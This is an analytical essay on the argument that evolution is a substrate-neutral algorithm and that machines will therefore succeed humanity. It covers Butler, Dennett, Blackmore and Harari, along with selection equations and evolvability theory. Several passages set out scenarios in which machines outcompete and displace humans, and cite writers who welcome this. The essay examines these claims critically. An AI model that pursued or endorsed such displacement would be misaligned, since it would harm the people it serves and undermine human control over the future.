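# Biological evolution as an algorithm and the argument that machines will succeed humans

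## What does the argument say, and where does it come from?

Biological evolution is change in the inherited features of a population over generations. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) explained much of that change by natural selection, and within four years a reader in New Zealand had applied the idea to machines. Later writers, who knew about computers, added that evolution is an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure that could run on a computer as well as in living things. Some of them concluded that machines will succeed humanity, meaning that machines will replace humans as the beings that control the future, whether or not humans die out.

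Most of these writers make the case in a few pages of loose prose. Put in order, the steps are:

1. Evolution is an algorithm, and it works the same way whatever material carries it out.
2. Genes, brains and computers all run algorithms, so one can compare them with each other.
3. Humans and machines compete for the same resources.
4. Machines have the advantage in that competition.
5. Machines will therefore displace humans.

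People who make these five claims often add that displacement would be right, or at least that people ought not to resist it. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Richard Sutton have both welcomed the prospect. But this further claim is a value judgement that the five steps don't imply, so someone can expect succession and still dread it.

### The terms

An algorithm is a procedure of definite steps that a person or a device can follow without understanding it. A pupil who has memorised long multiplication can get the right product without knowing why the method works. People disagree about whether an algorithm must also halt or have a goal. This matters for premise 1 because it is not obvious that evolution does either.

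A process is substrate-neutral if it depends on its steps and not on the material that carries them out. For example, multiplying 17 by 24 gives 408 on paper, on an abacus or in a chip. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described natural selection as substrate-neutral in 1995. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich agree in *The Selfish Machine?* that selection depends on neither DNA nor carbon, but they reject much of what people infer from this about machines.

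In natural selection, a population changes because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. When a patient takes an antibiotic, the few bacteria that happen to resist it keep dividing while the rest die, and soon most of the infection is resistant.

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the usual test for when this will happen. His 1970 version, which Boudry and Friederich quote, requires that individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour, that the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and that parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations. His 1985 version dropped the biological vocabulary and named three conditions, variation, differences in fitness, and heredity, which are each necessary and together sufficient. The bacteria meet all three because some resist the drug, the resistant ones divide more,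 and their daughters inherit the resistance. A population can meet the conditions more or less fully. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection because they reproduce at different rates but have no mutation or recombination to supply new variants. The conditions are easy to meet, and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that advanced AI systems will meet them.

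Fitness here means the expected number of copies or offspring that a variant leaves, not its merit. A tapeworm is fitter than its neighbour if its eggs survive better.

A replicator is anything that cells, people or machines copy and whose features affect how often they copy it. For example, a tune is a replicator if people keep humming it because it is catchy.

### Each step can fail alone

If an algorithm has to halt, then premise 1, that evolution is an algorithm, is false, because evolution does not halt. People would be no safer, since engineers could still build machines that outcompete them. Premise 1 could also be true but irrelevant, if no population of computers ever copied itself with heritable variation.

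The argument doesn't need premise 2 either. The tractors that displaced farm hands ran no algorithms, and whether brains compute made no difference to those jobs. In *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, the geneticist Walter Bodmer (2022) recalls hearing from a former occupant of his house that the farm there once had more than 30 workers. By Bodmer's account, three or four remained.

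Premise 3 fails if the two sides use different resources, or if they depend on each other so closely that neither gains when the other loses. Premise 4 fails if machines compete with people for land, electricity and money, and lose. A computer can calculate far faster than a person and still be unable to build its own replacement or keep a power station running. Step 5 also doesn't follow from the four before it. Cells with nuclei arose long ago and are more complex than bacteria in almost every way, yet bacteria are still everywhere. A weaker competitor may survive in a niche the stronger one leaves open. It may also control the terms of the competition, as people do now when they decide which programs to copy.

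The conclusion could come true even if the premises are false. For example, people might hand control to machines out of convenience, without any competition.

### Butler's joke

Samuel Butler left England to farm sheep in New Zealand, where he read the *Origin* soon after he arrived. On 13 June 1863, *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler traces the whole "mechanical kingdom" back to the lever and follows its development up to the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day. Since machines had developed so much faster than animals or plants, he asks what creature will follow man "in the supremacy of the earth". He answers that people are making their own successors by giving machines more and more self-regulating power, which will do for machines what intellect has done for humans.

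Butler writes that human choice, guided by usefulness, has played the part among machines that natural selection played among living things. He expects machines to domesticate people rather than slaughter them. Man will become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and will probably be better off than in his wild state, because the machines will need people to feed them, mend them and deliver their young. Butler first says that reproduction will always remain in human hands, but then allows that machines may develop reproductive organs, since people have an interest in giving them some.

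Butler's argument includes a loose form of premise 1, all of premise 4, and a version of step 5 in which humans lose their supremacy, but it does not involve algorithms. He comes close to denying premise 3, because he calls the interests of the two races inseparable. On whether succession would be right, he describes the machines as free of envy, greed and shame, and as superior to us in self-control as well as power, but then calls for all of them to be destroyed.

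By 1872 Butler had expanded the idea into three chapters of his satirical novel *Erewhon*, which some reviewers took as mockery of Darwin. Butler denied this in a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, in which he called the theory "obviously absurd" and said that he had first developed it "for mere fun". He had wanted to show how plausible an absurd proposition can be made to seem with a little ingenuity and distortion, and his real target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), by the theologian Joseph Butler. He repeated the denial publicly in the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, where he referred to a "specious misuse of analogy" but did not name the book he had in mind.

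Butler had some reason to play his theory down, since he was apologising to someone he admired, and he did keep returning to it. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the idea of self-reproducing machines, describes two more essays he published in 1865. One treats machines as extra human limbs, a view he later recalled believing more than the first. Commentators still disagree over whether he was supporting Darwin or criticising him. Most likely, the letter began as a joke that raised a question he couldn't stop thinking about. Even so, the step from "machines develop much as animals do" to "machines will rule" is an argument from analogy, and Butler offered it as an example of how such arguments go wrong.

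Soon afterwards, Alfred Marshall, later one of the founders of neoclassical economics, described a version that meets Lewontin's conditions. In "Ye Machine", which he read to a Cambridge discussion club around 1867, Marshall was mainly trying to work out how a mechanism could learn, but he added that such a machine might make others like itself. The descendants would vary slightly by accident, and those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run longest. They would therefore have the variation, heredity and differences in fitness that Lewontin listed a century later. The paper stayed unpublished until 1994, so it had little influence on the argument. George Eliot reached a wider public in 1879 with a chapter in which machines that repair and reproduce themselves, without being conscious, drive humanity to extinction.

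Boudry and Friederich complain that many of the early predictions, and some recent ones, rest on an outdated picture of selection as a force that pushes life towards perfection, with machines as the next step. The objection is fair to Butler's letter, which describes the history of machinery as an ascent, but it doesn't apply to Marshall, whose machines only need to find coal.

### Artificial life, and a biologist's reply

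In the late 1980s a small group of researchers began to build lifelike systems in software and called the field artificial life. The physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin predicted that "a new class of organisms" would probably emerge within fifty to a hundred years, between about 2040 and 2090 (Farmer and Belin 1990, *Artificial Life*). They expected people to design the first of these organisms, which would then reproduce and evolve into something else. The journalist Steven Levy quoted the prediction in the field's first popular history and advised readers to take a deep breath before reading it (Levy 1992, *Artificial Life*).

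The paper gives a numerical version of something like premise 2. Farmer and Belin estimated that the brain has ten billion neurons, each switching at 100 bits a second, for a total of a trillion bits a second. Computing power had been growing about a thousandfold every twenty years, so they expected computers to match the brain by about 2025. An error of a factor of a thousand would move that date by only two decades. They admitted that brains and computers are hard to compare. They also thought software was a more severe limit than hardware, because small changes break conventional programs. Similarly, the computer viruses of 1990 did not count as evolving by themselves, because random changes nearly always destroyed them and human programmers supplied the useful ones.

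Farmer and Belin differ from Darwin on the first premise. They use "evolution" in the broad sense of the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, to mean a general tendency of matter to organise itself, and they expect artificial organisms to evolve in a partly Lamarckian way, by passing on deliberate improvements. A human engineer with a commercial purpose would make these improvements at first, and later perhaps the organism itself would. This would make change very fast, which is their main reason for premise 4. The process would also no longer depend on blind variation, which made natural selection look like a mindless procedure.

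On premise 3, they say only that artificial life "may engender competition with humans". They support step 5 by arguing that no species has lasted forever and that humans have no reason to think themselves exempt. This shows that humanity will end or change at some point, but not what will come next. They make the value claim in a mild form, saying that to shun artificial life "without deeper consideration" shows a shallow anthropocentrism. They also call the path dangerous and single out military uses as frightening.

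Some of the founders of computing and artificial intelligence seem to have held this conclusion earlier, though not necessarily for the same reasons. Bodmer worked at Stanford under the geneticist and Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg, and he remembers a meeting at which Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy tried to persuade him that computers would evolve to succeed humans. He doesn't give a date or their reasons, and his account is one man's memory of a conversation, so it is evidence of little more than that they took the idea seriously.

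Bodmer replies to the argument, though he does not say whether he did so at the time. He accepts the first premise, since any replicating system is subject to Darwinian evolution once it can produce heritable variants that differ in how well they replicate. But he holds that computers cannot succeed humans that way unless they learn to copy themselves completely, without human intervention, and keep getting better at it. Butler had seen the same gap when he wrote about machines' lack of reproductive organs. Bodmer also claims that without replication computers can never be an existential threat, unless they set off a nuclear explosion by accident. That does not follow, because people could keep building dangerous machines in any number, and Bodmer himself worries about autonomous drones. His point counts against machines succeeding humans through evolution, but it does not rule out other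 routes.

### Blackmore's third replicator

The psychologist Susan Blackmore thinks the copying has already begun. In a 2008 lecture, she proposed that digital information is a new replicator. Her *Tremes* describes it as riding on the two before it, the gene and the meme. "Meme" is Richard Dawkins's word for whatever people copy when they imitate one another, such as songs, skills, recipes and religions. Each new replicator starts by using the products of the last as its copying machinery. Genes produced an ape that could imitate, the ape's imitation spread memes, and people who had acquired memes built computers.

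Blackmore (2009), in *Artificial, Self-Replicating Meme Machines*, treats copying, variation and selection as the steps of the "evolutionary algorithm" and tests for a third kind of replicator by asking who or what performs each step. A printing press does the copying, while authors do the varying and buyers the selecting. A search engine takes over part of the selecting. Once machines do all three, a new replicator exists. Blackmore says it already does, but also that people still do most of the selecting on the Internet, and the two claims are hard to reconcile under her own test. A year later, replying to readers of her essay, Blackmore (2010), in *Temes*, put the crucial step in the future, when artificial systems search out information for their own purposes.

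The dispute over memes also applies to this scheme. Critics object that memes are not discrete units, form no lineages, and change too much in each retelling to count as copies. The cultural evolution theorists Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd deny that cultural variants are replicators. Blackmore answers that some memes are discrete and some form lineages. The objection about fidelity does not apply to digital files, because computers copy them almost perfectly. But selection also needs variants, and near-perfect copying produces hardly any, so the variation must come from people or from programs that rewrite what they copy.

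Blackmore relies on premise 1 more heavily than anyone before her. Her version of premise 2 is about copied information, whereas other writers discuss algorithms that brains and computers run. Premise 3 corresponds to her point that computers use a growing amount of energy, and premise 4 to her remark that humans are "fragile, dim, low quality copying machines". She gives two versions of step 5. In 2009, she wrote that people become dispensable once machines can reproduce and power themselves. In 2010, she wrote that people may survive as suppliers of energy, much as mitochondria, which were once free-living, now power the cells that took them in. She leaves the reader to decide whether this is a tragedy or a beautiful story.

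### Organisms as algorithms

Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus*, published in English in 2016, brought premise 2 to a mass readership. Harari, a historian, describes the prevailing doctrine of the life sciences as the view that organisms are algorithms shaped by natural selection. An abacus gives the same sum whether it is made of wood or plastic, so on this doctrine he sees no reason why organic algorithms should stay ahead of electronic ones. In his version, machines only have to do people's work better than people do, until armies and employers no longer need most people. The machines don't have to evolve or copy themselves, so Bodmer's objection about replication doesn't apply. This version relies on premises 2 and 4 and replaces premise 3 with competition for jobs. Harari closes the book by asking whether organisms really are just algorithms, so he offers the conclusion as a possibility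 and does not endorse the premise.

The computer scientist Arlindo Oliveira starts from evolution. In the chapter *Cells, Bodies, and Brains* of *The Digital Mind* (2017), he describes it as an algorithm that has run for more than four billion years and designed every species on Earth. In his account, it works on digital sequences in DNA as a computer works on bits in memory, and it eventually produced the human brain, the most complex information-processing device known. This covers premise 1 and much of premise 2, and a reader could accept all of it without expecting machines to compete with anyone. He also calls evolution an "optimization algorithm", which is a stronger claim than premise 1. To optimise is to improve something by some measure, and the only measure fitness provides is the number of copies a variant can be expected to leave.

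## Is evolution by natural selection an algorithm?

The best-known defence of premise 1 is Dennett's *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), which argues that Darwin discovered the power of algorithms before anyone had the vocabulary to describe it. Dennett defines an algorithm as a formal process that logically must yield a certain sort of result whenever it runs, and he gives it three features. First, it is substrate-neutral. Second, its steps are mindless. A recipe for great chefs may include poaching the fish until it is almost done, but an algorithm has to specify the bottle, the pan and the burner setting, so that a "dutiful idiot" could follow it. Third, it always produces its result, whatever that is, if every step is carried out correctly.

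Natural selection seems to have all three features of an algorithm. Darwin knew nothing of DNA and had mistaken ideas about heredity, but his argument still worked because it required only that offspring resemble their parents, by whatever means. The steps take no intelligence, since organisms merely vary, die or breed. In 1867 an anonymous critic complained that, on Darwin's theory, one could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett quotes this complaint in *Evolution as Algorithm* (1995), a short conference paper, and agrees that this is what the theory implies.

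Evolution by natural selection is guaranteed only if a population meets conditions like Lewontin's. Dennett compares this with the advice to buy low and sell high, which makes anyone who follows it rich, but investors can't tell in time whether they are following it. Darwin filled most of his book with evidence that living things do meet the conditions.

### The selection rule

Dennett says that Darwin found a large class of related algorithms, not just one. The simplest applies to a very large population that reproduces asexually, so that each offspring is a copy of its one parent. Let p be a variant's share of the population, w its fitness, and p′ its share in the next generation. Then

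p′ = p × w / (mean w)

where mean w is the average fitness of the whole population. Multiplying by w counts the variant's offspring, and dividing by mean w turns the count back into a share.

Suppose that 1% of a population carries a variant with fitness 1.03 and the rest have fitness 1. Mean fitness is 0.01 × 1.03 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.0003, so the variant's share rises from 1% to about 1.03% after one generation. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.03 every generation, so the two groups are equal when 1.03^t = 99. That gives t = ln 99 / ln 1.03 ≈ 155.5, so carriers become the majority in generation 156. They make up 99% after roughly as many generations again. Reaching a majority would take just over three days for bacteria that divide every half-hour, and 3,900 years for humans at 25 years a generation.

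The same formula appears in probability theory as Bayes's rule, the rule for revising beliefs in light of new evidence. The new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability, times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a coin is biased to land heads 51.5% of the time, and a 99% chance that it is fair. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin is biased by 0.515/0.5, or 1.03, so this person's belief in the bias grows at the same rate as the variant and reaches roughly even odds after 156 heads in a row.

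Under Bayes's rule, a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero. An observer who gave no probability to a two-headed coin would never come to suspect one, even after a long run of heads. Likewise, selection can't introduce a variant that is absent from the population. It only changes the shares of variants that already exist, so new ones have to come from mutation.

Computer scientists know the formula as the multiplicative weights algorithm. In lecture slides, Christos Papadimitriou (2014) explains it with a set of experts who all start with equal weight. After each round, the algorithm multiplies each expert's weight by 1 + ε × gain, where the gain measures how well that expert did and ε is a small number that sets the speed of learning. It then rescales the weights to add up to one. In the long run, the algorithm does about as well as the best single expert, even though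 nobody knew at the start who that would be. Researchers have rediscovered the method repeatedly since the 1950s and use it on problems as different as zero-sum games and network congestion.

| | Natural selection | Bayes's rule | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has a share | variants | hypotheses | experts |
| Multiply the share by | fitness | probability of the evidence under the hypothesis | 1 + ε × gain |
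| Then divide by | mean fitness | overall probability of the evidence | total of the new weights |

The formulas for selection and Bayesian updating match exactly, but updating favours hypotheses that predicted the evidence, whereas selection favours variants that leave more copies. Barton, Novak and Paixão (2014), in *Diverse forms of selection in evolution and computer science*, describe genomes as the accumulated information from the survival and reproduction of past organisms. The Bayesian form makes this precise in one sense, because the variants' current shares summarise how well each has done so far.

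### Sex as a game between genes

Most animals and plants reproduce sexually, and mating breaks up successful combinations of genes, so the simple rule no longer applies to whole organisms. In *Algorithms, games, and evolution*, Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2014) showed that multiplicative weights reappears at the level of the single gene. They treat each gene as a player in a game. Its possible moves are its alleles, or versions, such as those for brown or blue eyes, and the frequency of an allele is the probability of that move. All the players receive the same payoff, which is the fitness of the organism they make up. Under weak selection, the standard equations for a sexual population are identical to those of this game when every player uses multiplicative weights.

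*On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (Meir and Parkes, 2015) gives a worked example. An allele called a2 has a fitness of 1.5 when paired with b1 and 1.2 when paired with b2, where b1 and b2 are alleles of another gene. If 40% of the population carries b1 and 60% carries b2, the average fitness of a2 is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 1.32. The population's average fitness is 1.005, so the share of a2 rises from 25% to 25% × 1.32 / 1.005, or 32.8%. This is the same selection rule, with an allele's average fitness across its partners in place of w. Chastain and colleagues call that average the allele's mixability. In their account, sex favours alleles that work adequately with many partners over alleles that excel with one.

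The theorem needs strong assumptions. One is weak selection, which means that all fitness values lie between 1 − s and 1 + s for some very small s. An earlier version of the proof, in Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2012), *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution*, also assumes an infinite population, random mating, non-overlapping generations, one copy of each gene per organism, independent inheritance of the genes, and no mutation. The 2012 paper justifies weak selection by appeal to the biologist Motoo Kimura's neutral theory, which attributes most evolutionary change to chance in the sampling of parents. This fits poorly with the assumption of an infinite population, in which that kind of chance has no effect.

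Meir and Parkes also found a gap in the proof. The proof assumes that genes are statistically independent, meaning that an organism's allele for one gene does not help predict its allele for another, but selection generally destroys this independence within a generation. They repaired the result by basing the rule on the alleles that each allele actually occurs with. The revised rule gives the change in each allele's frequency from one generation to the next, however strong selection is.

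The abstract of *Algorithms, games, and evolution* reports that multiplicative weights maximises a trade-off between cumulative performance and entropy, a measure of diversity. Meir and Parkes warn that this guarantees nothing about how fit the population ends up. Suppose that organisms with alleles A and B have fitness 1.03, those with a and b have 1.01, and the mixtures have 0.99. In a population that is almost entirely ab, a rare A nearly always occurs with b, does worse than a, and dies out. The population's fitness stays at 1.01, although 1.03 is possible. In Meir and Parkes's simulations with random fitness values, most populations failed to reach the best combination, and other researchers have constructed cases in which a sexual population never stabilises. Oliveira's phrase "optimization algorithm" is therefore too strong.

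The theorem also does not explain why sex exists. Papadimitriou believes that part of sex's role is to carry out the algorithm, but he had not proved this as of 2014, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of Life*.

### What selection cannot reach in a feasible time

Even if selection is an algorithm, it may be a slow one. In 2009 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a way to analyze which abilities could evolve in a reasonable number of generations. In his model, an organism responds to circumstances, each described by a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it is dark and whether food is near. In each circumstance, the best response is either to act or not to act. The genome encodes a rule for responding, and the rule's performance is its correlation with the ideal rule, which always gives the best response.

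As *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (2011) summarises the process, mutation produces a small pool of variants in every generation, and the fittest of them replaces the current genome. A class of ideal rules is evolvable if a single scheme of genomes and mutations reliably gets close to every rule in the class within limits on time and computation. Usually, the time may grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size (polynomial time). If the time doubles with every added feature (exponential time), even modest problems soon take longer than the age of the Earth.

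Suppose that all circumstances are equally common and that the organism should act only when three particular features are all present. A genome that checks one of the three gives the right response in 62.5% of cases, one that checks two is right in 87.5%, and one that checks all three is always right. Each added check improves the organism's responses, and Valiant proved that rules of this kind are evolvable under these conditions.

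Suppose instead that the organism should act when an odd number of the three features is present. Computer scientists call this a parity function. A genome that tracks any wrong set of features, even two of the three, is right exactly half the time, so selection has no effect until a mutation happens to produce the correct set. With 100 features there are about 10³⁰ possible sets. *Weak Evolvability Equals Strong Evolvability* (2009) reports Valiant's proof that parity functions are not evolvable, however the genome represents them.

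In 2008, Vitaly Feldman proved that a class of rules is evolvable in Valiant's model if and only if a learner could learn it by asking only how well each guess correlates with the right answers, without seeing individual examples. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020), a survey, sets out the theorem. A learner who does see examples can quickly work out a parity function by solving simultaneous equations, so evolution in Valiant's model is weaker than some ordinary methods of learning.

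The model behind these theorems may be too permissive or too strict. Feldman's construction can require very elaborate genomes, as *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* (2013) points out, so real mutations may not be able to produce some of what it counts as evolvable. On the other hand, parity problems may be rare in nature. *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) notes that few researchers have tested whether the provably evolvable rules do evolve in simulation.

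*The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) gives a similar warning, using a model closer to genetics. It examines how long a population takes to find a DNA sequence with a new function when all sequences outside the target zone are equally useless. DNA has four letters, so a random sequence differs from any given target at about three-quarters of its positions. If the function requires a closer match than that, random mutations tend to carry a nearby sequence away from the target, and the expected search time grows exponentially with the sequence's length. Neither running many independent searches at once nor sexual recombination shortens the search enough to avoid this exponential growth.

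Living things do contain long, functional genes, so something must shorten the search. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that gene duplication keeps supplying starting points only a few mutations from the target. Most attempts fail, but with a steady supply, one will probably succeed in polynomial time. If that is right, evolution reaches new functions mainly from similar existing ones, and the algorithm's speed depends heavily on where it starts.

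### No goal and no end

Evolution never halts, and some computer scientists reserve the word "algorithm" for procedures that provably do. Dennett replies that few programs in daily use would qualify, because most of them run in a loop and wait for the next instruction. The parts that a program calls on each pass through the loop usually do halt, and one generation of the selection rule is like one of those parts. Whether to require halting is a choice of definition, and it does not weaken premise 1, because no later step of the argument needs evolution to stop.

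An algorithm doesn't need a goal. Dennett's examples of pointless algorithms include a procedure that reliably puts a list of words in the wrong order and a tennis tournament whose final is between the losers of the semi-finals. He uses this point against people who think Darwin showed that evolution is a procedure for producing humans. A tournament must produce a winner, but it doesn't have to be a particular person. Similarly, evolution may have produced humans by an algorithm without being an algorithm for producing humans. By the same reasoning, it is not an algorithm for producing machines.

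### Luck

A new mutation with a 3% advantage can die out, although under the selection rule it always spreads. It starts as a single copy, and its bearer may leave no offspring. Suppose the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of chance events, with a mean of 1.03. The chance of leaving none is then e^(−1.03), or about 36%. Let q be the chance that the mutant's line eventually dies out. This happens only if the lines of all its offspring die out, so q = e^(1.03(q − 1)). The solution below 1 is about 0.94, so the mutation disappears about 94% of the time.

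Genetic drift is random change in how common variants are. It affects a useful mutation less as the number of copies grows. If 1% of a population of 10,000 carries the variant, there are 100 copies, and the chance that the variant dies out is only about 0.3%. The forecast of 156 generations is therefore fairly reliable from that starting point, but it would be badly wrong for a single new mutant.

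Dennett answers that algorithms often make good use of chance. A pupil doing long division can guess a digit at random and correct it if it doesn't fit. He also describes a coin-tossing tournament with 1,024 players, which is certain to produce someone who has won ten tosses in a row, although that person is no more likely than anyone else to win the next one. A tennis tournament mixes luck with skill. Bumpy courts would increase the role of luck, but better players would still tend to reach the later rounds. Natural selection resembles the tennis tournament, and Dennett says that such algorithms are "guaranteed to tend" towards certain results.

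This weakens his original third feature, but the weaker version is good enough. The mutant's 6% chance of survival follows strictly from the assumptions. If the same mutation arises 80 separate times, the chance that at least one copy survives is over 99%.

Neutral change is a harder case. If all variants are equally fit, the selection rule gives p′ = p, so their shares should stay the same. In a finite population the shares drift anyway, until one variant has replaced all the others. In a population of N organisms with one copy of the gene each, a new neutral mutation has a 1/N chance of replacing the other variants. A computer can simulate this with a random number generator, so drift is as algorithmic as selection. But Dennett wanted the algorithm to explain how organisms come to fit their surroundings, and drift does not produce that fit.

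Dennett accused the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who stressed accident and the constraints of bodily development, of resisting the idea that evolution is just an algorithmic process. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *Review of Darwin's Dangerous Idea by Daniel C. Dennett*, sees no conflict, since an algorithm can include random steps. She seems to be right, in which case calling evolution an algorithm does not settle how much of life's history selection explains. Mitchell also points out that Darwin's theory, as it stands, cannot predict when evolution will produce greater complexity or how long that will take. Someone who expects evolution to lead from people to more capable machines would need to know both.

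### Possibilities that nobody can list

The biologist Stuart Kauffman objects that evolution keeps creating possibilities that nobody could have listed beforehand. His example in *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009) is the swim bladder, which was a possible next step once there were lungfish, but not before there were multicellular animals. He argues that nobody can assign probabilities to the possibilities without a complete list of them. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) develops this into the claim that no law entails how the living world will evolve.

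Kauffman extended the argument with the computer scientist Andrea Roli in *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024). An engine block can serve as a paperweight, but nobody can deduce from this that it can also crack coconuts. Set theory defines two sets as equal when they have the same members, but nobody can list all the uses of an engine block or of a screwdriver, so nobody can prove that the two sets of uses are identical. Kauffman and Roli conclude that no mathematics based on set theory, which is nearly all of mathematics, can be used to deduce the future evolution of the biosphere.

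The last step goes too far, because mathematicians prove theorems about the real numbers although no list can contain them all. One can also describe evolution without mentioning uses, for example as a change in DNA sequences, of which there are exactly 4ᴸ of length L. This description avoids the problem Kauffman and Roli might object to, that uses, unlike numbers, have no clear boundaries. Nobody has to list an algorithm's results in advance either, just as a pupil can learn long multiplication without a list of all possible products.

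The objection is stronger against the mathematical models. Bayes's rule starts from a fixed set of hypotheses, multiplicative weights from a fixed set of experts, and Valiant's model from a fixed ideal rule. But living things change one another's surroundings, so the set of variants and their fitness both change. The selection rule takes fitness as an input and does not calculate it, so someone could know every step of the algorithm and still be unable to predict what will evolve.

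### Do planets compute?

Computers can use equations to calculate the orbits of planets, but the planets themselves don't calculate anything. Populations may likewise follow the selection rule without computing it, since no part of a bacterial colony stores p or divides by the mean fitness. If following a rule in this sense is enough to make a process an algorithm, then premise 1 is true of evolution only because every process is an algorithm.

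Dennett guesses that any process could be treated as an algorithm, including the way surf sorts grains of sand by size, and asks "So what?" He cares whether the description explains anything. When a blacksmith repeatedly heats and cools a piece of metal, its crystals partly break up and settle into a stronger arrangement. Programmers borrowed this procedure to search for good solutions to problems unrelated to metal, which suggests that the steps explain the improvement. In Edge's *The Computational Perspective*, Dennett also admits that computation is "a murky idea".

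A better answer is that selection in a computer can be real selection, whereas a simulated planet has no gravity. If programs copy themselves with errors that later copies inherit, and some leave more copies than others, they are evolving in the full sense, because the computer actually copies them. Substrate neutrality therefore holds for selection but not for gravity, whether or not a colony of bacteria computes anything.

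So premise 1 holds as a conditional statement, which is how the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* interprets Lewontin's conditions. If a population meets them, whatever it is made of, the variants that leave more copies will tend to spread, without anyone having to understand or intend it. The premise gives no reason to think that evolution optimises or leads towards intelligence. It applies to machines only if a population of machines meets the conditions, and even then it doesn't show whether machines or people would be fitter.

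## Can genes and brains be described as algorithms too?

Premise 2 extends the word "algorithm" from evolution to two of its products, genes and brains. Someone who says that a gene or a brain is an algorithm may be making any of three claims:

- Simulation claim: a computer can reproduce what the system does by following an algorithm.
- Execution claim: the system itself carries out an algorithm.
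- Identity claim: the system is nothing but an algorithm, so anything else that ran the same steps would be the same in every way that matters.

A computer can calculate the orbits of the planets, so the simulation claim is true of them, but the other two claims are not. The execution claim is also true of a mechanical cash register, because its wheels add numbers. The identity claim is false even of the register, which has weight and holds coins, as no algorithm does. A computer can simulate anything that carries out an algorithm, so the execution claim implies the simulation claim, but the planets show that the reverse doesn't hold.

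### How cells read genes

To make a protein, a cell first copies a gene from DNA into RNA, a string written in four chemical letters, A, C, G and U. A structure called the ribosome then moves along the string three letters at a time. Of the 64 possible triplets, 61 stand for one of 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and the other three mean "stop". The string AUG-GCU-UGG-UAA therefore gives a chain of methionine, alanine and tryptophan, which ends at the stop triplet UAA.

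The mapping from triplets to amino acids is a lookup table, implemented by small adaptor molecules. Each one recognises a triplet at one end and carries an amino acid at the other. Different adaptors give a different table. For example, UGA is a stop signal in most of a human cell, but it specifies tryptophan in the mitochondria. *‘Genetic Coding’ Reconsidered* describes a dispute among philosophers and historians over whether to take the word "code" literally, as if the triplets had meanings. The claim that cells execute an algorithm holds here either way, because an algorithm can run without anything understanding it. But the table fixes only the order of the amino acids. Physical forces fold the finished chain into its working shape, with no lookup table involved.

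Cells also switch genes on and off. The French biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod worked out the classic case, the *lac* operon. This is a row of genes that the gut bacterium *E. coli* uses to take up and digest the sugar lactose. A repressor protein sits on the DNA and blocks these genes until lactose arrives and a molecule made from it pulls the repressor off. Glucose is a better fuel, and when it runs out, an activator protein binds beside the genes and speeds up their copying into RNA.

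| Lactose | Glucose | Repressor | Activator | Genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | blocks | helps | off |
| absent | present | blocks | does not help | off |
| present | absent | gone | helps | on |
| present | present | gone | does not help | barely on |

The operon's genes are fully on only if lactose is present and glucose is absent, a logical rule like those engineers build into circuits. In 2003 Yaakov Setty, Uri Alon and colleagues measured the operon's activity under about a hundred combinations of its two chemical signals and found four distinct levels of output, where a pure logic gate would have two. Their model suggested that a few mutations could make the same stretch of DNA behave much more like a pure "and" or a pure "or" gate. Selection could therefore adjust the rule, which is a reason to think that following the rule is part of the operon's function.

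### Is there a genetic programme?

In 1961 Jacob and Monod described the genome as containing a programme for making proteins and the means of controlling it. That same year the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr used the word "program" for the information in DNA that guides an organism's development and behaviour. *Out of date* summarises the work of the historian Lily Kay, who traced this vocabulary to cybernetics, information theory and electronic computing. Biologists were already borrowing it in the mid-1940s, before anyone knew the structure of DNA, so they did not get the idea of a programme from studying the molecule.

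The philosopher Daniel Nicholson argued in 2014 that the genetic programme is an incoherent model of development. DNA does nothing without a cell that is already organised, and the proteins that read genes are themselves products of genes. He also denies that someone with a complete description of an egg could compute the adult from it. Fruit flies show how much the cell contributes. A fly's head forms at the end of the egg where its mother left RNA from a gene called *bicoid*. If she can't supply it, the embryo develops without a head, even if its own DNA contains a working copy of the gene.

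Circularity alone does not defeat the program metaphor, because programmers routinely use an old version of a compiler, the program that translates code for the machine, to build the next version. The *bicoid* case is a stronger objection because it shows that some of the instructions are in the layout of the egg. The physiologist Denis Noble concludes in *Biophysics and systems biology* that DNA is better viewed as a database than as a program. He argues that anyone who wants to keep the metaphor has to treat the program as spread across the DNA and the rest of the organism.

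*Bacteria as computers making computers* defends the opposite view, that a cell keeps its genome separate from the machinery that reads it, much as a computer keeps software separate from hardware. Some experimental evidence supports this. In 2007 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute put the bare genome of one species of bacterium into cells of another, and the descendants had the features of the donor species. But the recipients were living cells of a closely related species, so the experiment also fits Noble's view that the genome needs a suitable organism around it.

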